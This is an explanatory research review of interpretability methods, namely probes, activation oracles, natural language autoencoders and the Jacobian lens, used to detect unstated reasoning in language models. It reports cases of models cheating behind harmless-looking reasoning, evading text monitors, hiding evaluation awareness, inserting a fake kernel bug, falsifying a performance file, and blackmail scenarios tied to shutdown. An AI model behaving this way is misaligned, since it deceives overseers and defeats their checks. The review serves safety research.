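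The most direct test of probes on reasoning trained to look harmless comes from *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. The researchers rewarded open models both for succeeding at a task and for reasoning that a monitor judged harmless. The models learned to produce harmless-looking reasoning but kept cheating, as in OpenAI's earlier experiments on its own closed models.

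One of the two settings used Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a collection of short Python exercises, in a version that can be solved honestly or by cheating. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) describes a similar set-up, in which the model can see one test of its program while the evaluators hold back others. The usual way to cheat is to write a program that just returns the output the visible test expects.

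The other setting was Largest Island, a puzzle about finding the biggest connected block of ones in a grid of zeros and ones. Here the model could earn the reward only by cheating. An earlier study, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, shows one way this puzzle can allow cheating. The model in that study could run commands in a folder whose only file, the answer checker, also contained the correct answer.

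The researchers trained linear probes on residual-stream activations at the reasoning tokens. The probes kept high recall even after the models had learned to evade the text monitor.

A monitor needs a low false positive rate as well as high recall, because a probe that flagged every response would have a recall of 100%. The MBPP setting is therefore more informative than Largest Island, since it allows a comparison between honest and dishonest solutions. In Largest Island every rewarded attempt is a cheat, so a probe could do well by recognising the puzzle. The monitor's reward also depended on the text, so the models were under pressure to change what they wrote but had no direct incentive to change the activations that the probes used.

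The study also found that cheating caused the activations at the reasoning tokens to diverge from those at the answer tokens. A probe trained on finished answers may therefore fail on the reasoning that led to them, so researchers have to validate it at the tokens where they will use it.

### Decoding the answer before the model states it

Probes can also detect a conclusion that the model has reached but not yet written. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought short at many points and tried to predict the final answer by applying a probe to the activations so far, by making the model answer immediately, and by asking another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whether the text already indicated an answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B on general-knowledge questions from MMLU and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

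Ordinary linear probes on a single token performed near chance. The researchers succeeded with attention probes, which first take a weighted average of the activations across the text. In the simplest form, with x<sub>t</sub> as the activation at token t, the score for one answer is

s = w · Σ a<sub>t</sub>x<sub>t</sub>, where a<sub>t</sub> = exp(q · x<sub>t</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(q · x<sub>j</sub>).

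Training sets both w and q, so the probe can give most of the weight to the few tokens that carry the answer.

On the MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the text indicated a conclusion. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the eventual answer was at least 90% throughout. In one of these, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and then went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

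Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the probe's accuracy grew than the text monitor's, and found a smaller gap on the harder GPQA questions than on MMLU. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU but 0.012 on GPQA, where the model seems to have worked out its answer as it wrote. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

If a model's answer is already settled but its written reasoning keeps deliberating, the text misdescribes the model's state. This doesn't require any intent to deceive. Boppana and colleagues point out that training rewards correct answers and does little to encourage a model to be brief or state its conclusion early. Still, their result shows that reasoning text can look like an open investigation when the outcome is already settled.

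Probes can detect some decisions even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning tokens. When they shifted the activations along the probe's direction, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applies the difference-of-means method at the colon after "Let's think step by step", so the probe cannot use any information from the reasoning text.

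Probes that use later tokens are harder to interpret. A model weighing several options names them one by one, and its activations just before each name must contain the information needed to write it. A probe may therefore detect the upcoming name rather than the eventual answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these two signals using puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate before the right one. Just before the wrong name appeared, one probe identified that name 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to identify the eventual answer from the same activations, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The eventual answer became easy to detect only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion, with accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens before to 85.7% one token before.

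Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a probe that covered all the reasoning so far, and found the final answer much easier to read than the next candidate. The other experiment had the opposite result, but it used a different model, task and type of probe, so it does not overturn the MMLU result, and the cause of the reversal is unknown.

At the end of the reasoning, a probe may only recover what the model has just written. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe for a model's decision had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about as good as a classifier that used only text (0.631). The probe's AUC then jumped to 0.976 at the end. If a probe agrees with the stated reason at that point, the agreement is not evidence that the model had that reason before writing it.

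### A signal beneath a clean text, and a silence

When a well-validated probe flags a response and a good reader finds nothing in the text, that is evidence of concealment. The evidence is stronger when the hidden state is more common. Suppose a probe with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% is run on 10,000 responses whose reasoning looks clean. If 200 of them hide a cheat, the probe flags 180 of those and 98 of the others, so about two in three flags are right. If only 10 hide a cheat, it flags 9 of those and about 100 of the others, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong. Even a correct flag shows only that the information is present. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, notes that an accurate probe does not prove that the model uses what the probe detects.

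To estimate how often a state occurs, researchers can correct for the probe's errors. If the probe flags a share r of all interactions, then

s = (r − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

Suppose a probe for some internal state has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%, and it flags 10% of a model's interactions. The state is then present in about 15% of all interactions. If the model mentions the state in 3% of interactions, the disclosure rate is about 20%.

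Now suppose the developer trains the model further and the probe flags only 4%. If the probe works as well as before, the state has become rarer, falling from 15% to about 5%. But if the probe's sensitivity has dropped to 20%, the state is about as common as before. The flag rate alone cannot distinguish these cases, and the same ambiguity arises when the model's text stops showing signs of the state.

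A deception probe can lose sensitivity for several reasons. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that a model's internal representations drift during reinforcement learning, which can stop a probe from firing even when nobody penalises the model for triggering it. When Zhou and Tao used a probe at a different token from the one where they had validated it, it scored almost zero while the model cheated in more than 95% of its final attempts. A deception probe may also have nothing to detect if the model believes its own rationalisation.

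## Can activations be translated into the words a model left unsaid?

A probe detects one property, which researchers have to choose and label before training. Probes therefore won't find a suspicion or motive that nobody thought to look for. Two newer tools use a language model to put activations into words, so a researcher can ask about any property or read a description of what an activation contains.

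### Questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study, the target. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation from the target at each placeholder. If v is the target's activation and h is the oracle's own activation at that position, the new value is

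h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from different layers are added at a similar strength. The oracle then answers in ordinary text.

The training set had about a million questions with known answers. Some were about the target's system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation), others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were about which words came just before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on models that gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although it had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model.

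### Descriptions without a question

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates activations into text without needing a question or known answers. Anthropic researchers introduced it in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues). It consists of two models, both made from copies of the target model. A verbaliser turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information in the original.

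One round of training works like this:

1. Record an activation h from one layer of the target, typically about two-thirds of the way through, and scale it to length 1.
2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a word. The verbaliser writes a description z, made up of four or five short passages.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that produced h. Its output is an estimate of the activation, AR(z).
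4. Measure the squared distance between h and AR(z), and adjust both models to make it smaller.

The quantity to minimise, averaged over many activations and descriptions, is

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because the error cannot pass back through the text it samples. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to the smallest error more likely.

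This procedure fails if both models start as plain copies of the target. The verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to this style. Without the warm start, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved, because L does not require readable English.

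Researchers report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. The FVE is 0 if the guess is always h̄ and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄ and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. Anthropic's NLAs had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

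An unprompted description can contain something nobody would have asked about. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched to it, and before the prompt gave any plausible clue. The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker could have guessed a plausible answer from the question. They also trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction.

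### Unspoken suspicion in Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 rarely mentions that it might be in a test, although it is good at recognising tests when asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for this unstated recognition. They picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. A second model checked whether each description referred to an evaluation, and the researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the second model on 97% of them.

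They applied the method to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, and for comparison to transcripts of real work with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The method flagged two of 50 coding transcripts (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's text never mentioned testing.

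In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer without mentioning a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The 5% threshold is not far above the rate for ordinary work. Two of the 50 coding transcripts were flagged, so the true rate for coding could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation that barely exceeds 5% is therefore weak evidence on its own.

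Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect this belief and checked whether the flag rate changed as expected. For example, they compared the flag rates in evaluations and real use.

A second check was steering, which means adding a vector to the activations. The vector was the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched prompt. On six evaluations, adding the vector raised the flag rate and subtracting it lowered the rate. These included MMLU and GPQA Diamond, where the text never mentioned testing.

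For the third check, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. A bare chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab. The flag rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

Adding the steering vector is the least convincing of these manipulations, because the verbaliser takes the altered activations as input and its output may just reflect what the researchers added. Subtracting the vector is more informative, since the rate can fall only if the activations already contained some of the content being removed. The realism edits don't alter the activations directly, but they change the prompt's style as well as its plausibility.

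Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state encoding artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to all three checks in the same way. Some of the descriptions that counted as aware fit this reading, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding problems. A model can recognise a benchmark's format without treating the task as a test.

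Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the flag rate moves in the same direction as the model's belief. A rate of 20% does not mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time, so the rate cannot serve as s in the equation m = s × d. It also depends heavily on the choice of 50 tokens. If each description had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the method would flag about 40% of transcripts with no awareness. The researchers therefore recommend using the rate only for comparisons. Even comparing two models requires the reader to work equally well on both.

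The blackmail evaluation was the only one where the model's text mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts, yet surprisingly, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the text did. Sampling explains part of this, because the remark takes up a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. If it filled 1% of the response, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60% of the time. But the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark did not mention testing either, and the researchers have not explained why. If the NLA can miss a suspicion that the model has just written down, the lack of a flag is poor evidence that the model has no unwritten suspicion.

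### False details and better-supported themes

NLA descriptions contain many false statements, or confabulations. For example, the verbaliser claimed that a text about Korean historical records referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract such claims from the descriptions and check them against the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and most of the false claims were at least related to the subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though reconstruction improved.

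Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and repeated claims. This is sensible for claims about the text, which are the only ones they could check. They have no comparable error rate for claims about motives, such as "the model is trying to avoid detection". Repetition is also weaker evidence for these claims, because a verbaliser that tends to attribute motives would do so from token to token.

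What an NLA reveals can depend on the layer it reads. In an audit of a model with a planted objective, an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the objective, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar effect in six versions of Qwen3-8B with secret words. Their verbaliser named the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer, although it had trained only on layer 24. They then trained a verbaliser that received 28 layers at once. It was better at finding the secret words and did about as well as the original, or better, on their other tests.

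Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims. For the last 50 rounds of training, they had a judge reward true statements about the text and penalise false ones. When they used this reward for longer, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward applies only to claims the judge can check, so any improvement in claims about the model's motives would have to be indirect.

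### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as reflecting the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the part about vocabulary alone, so the part about the model's purpose could be false without making the reconstruction any worse. A good reconstruction shows that a description identifies the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does.

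Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the score depends on individual claims, using a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), but the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, most of the score seems to come from the description's gist.

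Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee a readable truth. Suppose a verbaliser writes "honest" wherever it would have written "deceptive", and the other way round, while the reconstructor reverses the swap before doing its work. If AV is the verbaliser and σ is the swap, then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

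Every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but a human reader now reads the opposite of the truth. The proof does not show that training produces such a code, and the warm start makes this particular swap unlikely. But the warm start can also go wrong. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an NLA on implausible explanations. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. The standard version reached 0.70, with 7.6% of its claims plausible.

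To see what a monitor can learn in practice, Denamganaï took 96 real conversations and had a model write a short true account of one aspect of each. The model also wrote up to eight false versions that changed one or two details. A language model then read the NLA's description and picked the account that matched it. Because the wording of the accounts can give the answer away, Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from a different conversation and used that score as the baseline:

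gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) = 12%

That result is for Qwen2.5-7B. For Gemma-3-12B the gain was about 25%, and an activation oracle that Denamganaï asked only to describe the text reached 19%. A monitor reading the transcript gained 99.7%. When the false accounts came from other conversations, the monitor reading Qwen's descriptions scored 0.857, so the descriptions conveyed the subject of a conversation much better than its details.

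Those facts were all in the transcript, so a monitor could read them without an NLA. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether an NLA's descriptions reveal that a hint caused a model's answer when the model writes no reasoning. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and no monitor that read them gained more than 8%.

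Anthropic responds to such criticism by treating descriptions as hypotheses to be confirmed by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that independent confirmation is hardest to get for hidden goals and evaluation awareness, where developers most want the tool. They propose editing the disputed part of a description, reconstructing activations from the original and edited versions, and steering the model with the difference between them. This would test the disputed claim against the model's behaviour.

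Bazzani and Mossing provide some evidence that NLAs can reveal things a model does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 wordings of the request, Qwen was more accurate when given a few NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the document. The descriptions must therefore contain true information that Qwen failed to use when it read the document. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the document alone, so an NLA has less to add in a stronger model. The test also covers only facts about documents, which are easier to check than motives.

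Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes closer to concealment. Qwen3-8B had to look up facts with a broken tool, and they kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". But how often such phrases appeared varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

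The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor relied on it far less, which suggests the original pair had developed its own convention.

Evidence of private conventions is weaker in larger models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French did little harm to reconstruction. In Denamganaï's tests, Gemma's reconstructor distinguished true from false accounts about as well as Qwen's when both read Qwen's descriptions. When both read Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did better on one version of the test, so Gemma's describer and reconstructor may share some private conventions.

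Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model to keep chosen content readable by a probe, which can then check the verbaliser's claims. In Pythia-160M, a very small language model, such a probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. But the developer has to choose the content in advance, which removes much of the reason for using an NLA instead of a probe.

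### Blind spots

An oracle trained to read activations can also learn to leave something out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, expecting it to specialize in that copy. The results below are for copies that gave clues to the word without writing it.

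| Source of the oracle's training activations | Oracle names the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% |

The blind spot was specific to the word. When the researchers trained a model with both secrets, the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A probe could still detect the word in the oracle's own activations, and removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 partly restored its ability to name the word. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was in all the training activations but never part of a correct answer.

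The same could happen with a real concern. If a model suspected a test in almost every conversation, an oracle trained on its activations might learn to treat the suspicion as background. Training the oracle on an earlier version of the model is the obvious precaution. Anthropic usually starts its NLAs from early versions of a model, and reports that they seem to transfer well to other versions. An earlier version helps only if it predates the concern, and some behaviours may already be present at the end of the first stage of training.

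Blind spots are not inevitable. The NLA that revealed a planted objective did so even though it had started as a copy of the model with that objective. Bersia and Gaintseva's result does show that a reader can miss information that a probe still finds, but it comes from artificial secrets in a single model family, and the differences were smaller for copies that refused outright to discuss the secret.

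### Guessing from context

An oracle's correct answer may not reflect the target's internal state. Oracles are trained largely to predict words near an activation, so an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) calls this text inversion. The study tested for it with pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. For example, one prompt gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its area. The researchers inserted identical neutral phrases into the model's reasoning on both problems and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly identified the missing fact. This result is evidence against the oracle only if the activations at those phrases encoded the difference between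 the two problems.

An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. The study tested oracles on the politically sensitive subjects that Qwen models give false answers about. The oracles answered at least as well without activations as with them, because they came from the same model family and already contained the relevant knowledge.

Sycophancy was a harder test, because the model's reasoning justified the user's preferred answer without mentioning the preference. The oracle distinguished these responses from others with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.60. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on the data it was trained on.

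*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the poor performance on yes-or-no questions to a bias towards answering "No". On the paper's sycophancy test, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, but its AUC was 0.83 when calculated from the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This bias does not fully explain the earlier result, which was already an AUC. It could have lowered that AUC only if the earlier researchers had calculated it from the oracle's answers rather than the probabilities.

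Bauer and colleagues also changed the training questions to make text inversion less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split chains of thought in two and wrote questions about the second part. The answers had to be hard to guess from the text of the first part, but plausibly present in its activations. The new questions and other changes, such as reading five layers at once, together raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They acknowledge that their oracles still often invent details, and that in many settings a person could learn the same thing by reading the chain of thought.

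Asking the oracle repeatedly can filter out many of its inventions. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then took ten answers for each item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, with 94.3% of the answers correct. The filter therefore gave correct answers for about 18% of all items, well under half as many as single answers did. With the filter, an auditor can trust the oracle's reports more but has to expect to miss more of what the model left unsaid.

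## Can one read what a model is ready to say but does not?

A language model writes an NLA's descriptions, so they can contain inventions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which avoids this problem because it uses no second model. It multiplies an activation by a fixed matrix and lists the words that such an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. A reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer, and the researcher does not have to choose a property in advance. The drawback is that the output is only a list of words.

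### From the next word to possible words

The J-lens builds on an older tool, the logit lens. After its last layer, a model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W<sub>U</sub>, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

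logit lens(h) = softmax(W<sub>U</sub> norm(h))

The result shows what the model would output next if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the model. Earlier layers represent the same concepts along different directions, so the result there is often gibberish.

The J-lens adds an estimate of what the remaining layers do. A small change to the activation at layer ℓ and token t changes the final residual stream at that token and at every later one. The Jacobian is the table of these effects, with one slope for each pair of numbers, and the J-lens uses its average:

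J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[ ∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> ], with t′ ≥ t

lens(h<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax(W<sub>U</sub> norm(J<sub>ℓ</sub> h<sub>ℓ</sub>))

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 ordinary passages of 128 tokens, and over all pairs of positions t and t′ within them.

Averaging across contexts separates a word the model could say from the word it is about to say. In any one context, a concept's effect depends on the task. A representation of a spider makes "eight" more likely if the question is about legs, and "silk" if it is about webs. Over a thousand unrelated passages, these task-specific effects largely cancel out, leaving a general tendency to say "spider" when the context calls for it. Because the average includes later positions, the method can detect a concept long before the model writes it.

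In a toy example, each of a model's activations is a pair of numbers, and its vocabulary has two words, "code" and "fake". In the final layer, the first number is the score for "code" and the second the score for "fake". In the middle layer under study, the order is reversed, so an activation of (3, 1) means "fake" is strongly present and "code" weakly.

Suppose there are only two contexts. In the first, suspecting a fake makes the model more likely to write code, perhaps to check something. In the second, it makes the model less likely to write code, perhaps because it declines the task.

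| Method | Score for "code" | Score for "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 3 | 1 |
| Jacobian from the first context | 2×3 + 2×1 = 8 | 2×3 = 6 |
| Jacobian from the second context | −2×3 + 2×1 = −4 | 2×3 = 6 |
| Average of the two Jacobians | 0×3 + 2×1 = 2 | 2×3 = 6 |

The logit lens ranks "code" first because it uses the numbers in the wrong order. The Jacobian from the first context also ranks "code" first, which correctly predicts what the model will write there. Only the average Jacobian ranks "fake" first in that context. Dividing its two scores by their root mean square gives 0.45 for "code" and 1.34 for "fake", and softmax then gives "fake" a probability of 71%.

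The article *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. The logit lens showed the spider only after layer 26.

The J-lens does not always improve much on the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two on six kinds of prompt that require an unstated intermediate concept. The J-lens recovered more of these concepts on all six, but only modestly more on two. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a test on another open model, Minerva-7B, in which the J-lens found a suppressed word in 25 prompts and the logit lens in 21, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.125).

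### The J-space and silent reasoning

Each word in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction, which is a row of the matrix W<sub>U</sub>J<sub>ℓ</sub>. There are more words than dimensions, so a mixture of enough directions can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They define the J-space as the set of points of the form

a<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>k</sub>v<sub>k</sub>, with every a<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0

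where the v<sub>i</sub> are J-lens directions and k is usually at most 25. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such point. It never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations.

This small part carries much of the model's unwritten reasoning. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activation's "spider" component with an "ant" component, the model answered 6. Similar swaps on 50 such questions produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

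The researchers also compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. For 90 questions, they built a representation of the intermediate concept without using the J-lens and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, did so in 28% of cases, but in only 6% when they kept the J-space fixed. The remainder had apparently worked mostly by altering the J-space in later layers.

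To see what fails without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, across a band of layers. They left in place the directions for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step fell from near-perfect to almost zero. Its summaries, translations and sonnets were much worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

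On school mathematics problems, the same damage did much less harm when Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The written steps seem to replace some of what the J-space does. This fits the bottleneck argument for trusting the chain of thought, but it also means a model can keep a short piece of reasoning in the J-space without writing it out.

There is little outside evidence on whether the J-space exists in other models. In a commentary that Anthropic invited, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026) independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the J-space depends on a model's size. They compare the J-space to a "global workspace", a mechanism proposed in neuroscience that makes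 a few pieces of information available to many brain processes at once. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* finds the J-space important for safety whether or not that comparison holds.

### Suspicious words in tests and trained models

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to Sonnet 4.5 in a version of the blackmail scenario from the NLA study, in which the model reads emails about an affair and about its own planned shutdown. Before the model had written anything, the lens's readouts included "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. Readouts from early in the prompt also included "fake" and "fictional".

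The researchers then tested whether this recognition was keeping the model from blackmail. They chose 28 words and word fragments related to artificiality, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ablated (removed) their directions from the activations. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180.

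The ablation was partly bound to reduce the mentions, because the ablated directions are the ones that lead the model to write those words. The blackmail is more informative, because nothing in the ablation directly promoted it. The researchers compared the altered runs only with unaltered ones, so it is unclear how much of the effect would come from removing any 28 directions. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Sonnet 4.5 was also not concealing its suspicion, since it wrote it down in most unaltered runs.

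Two episodes from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 come closer to concealment. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating-system kernel and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the verb "add", before any word suggesting deception had appeared in its text. In the other, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held it. As the model typed the false values, the J-lens showed "manipulation", which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) interprets as a sign of the model's intentions.

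Interpreting individual episodes requires caution because a J-lens reading contains so many words. Ten words at each of 25 layers make 250 for a single token, so a determined reader could find something suspicious in many innocent transcripts. The words are also ambiguous, and only the context shows what they refer to. In the blackmail scenario, "fake" seems to refer to the emails, which suggests that the model is aware of a test. In the kernel episode, it seems to refer to what the model itself is about to do, which suggests an intention to deceive.

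Model organisms allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can apply the same word list to a model without the planted property. Gurnee and colleagues used one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and become more broadly misaligned, to the point of writing malicious code. Its developers had fine-tuned it on invented documents about cheating, rewarded it on real coding tasks, and then given it safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the researchers made each response begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared in the top ten. These words were common in the misaligned model, even when the request was for a function to check credit-card numbers, and almost absent in a baseline model.

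The words were already common after the model was fine-tuned on documents, before it received any reward for cheating. The J-lens may therefore have detected, at least in part, an association between coding and text about cheating rather than a plan to cheat on the current task. Rewarding the model for coding strengthened the signal, and safety training weakened but did not remove it.

The other model organism had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this objective. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words on every kind of prompt, including "What is 17 times 23?", but never in the baseline model. The logit lens showed neither word. This is good evidence that the J-lens can reveal a planted objective. But because the words appeared on every kind of prompt, they cannot show which answers the objective affected, so the method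 is more useful for auditing a model than for checking a particular chain of thought.

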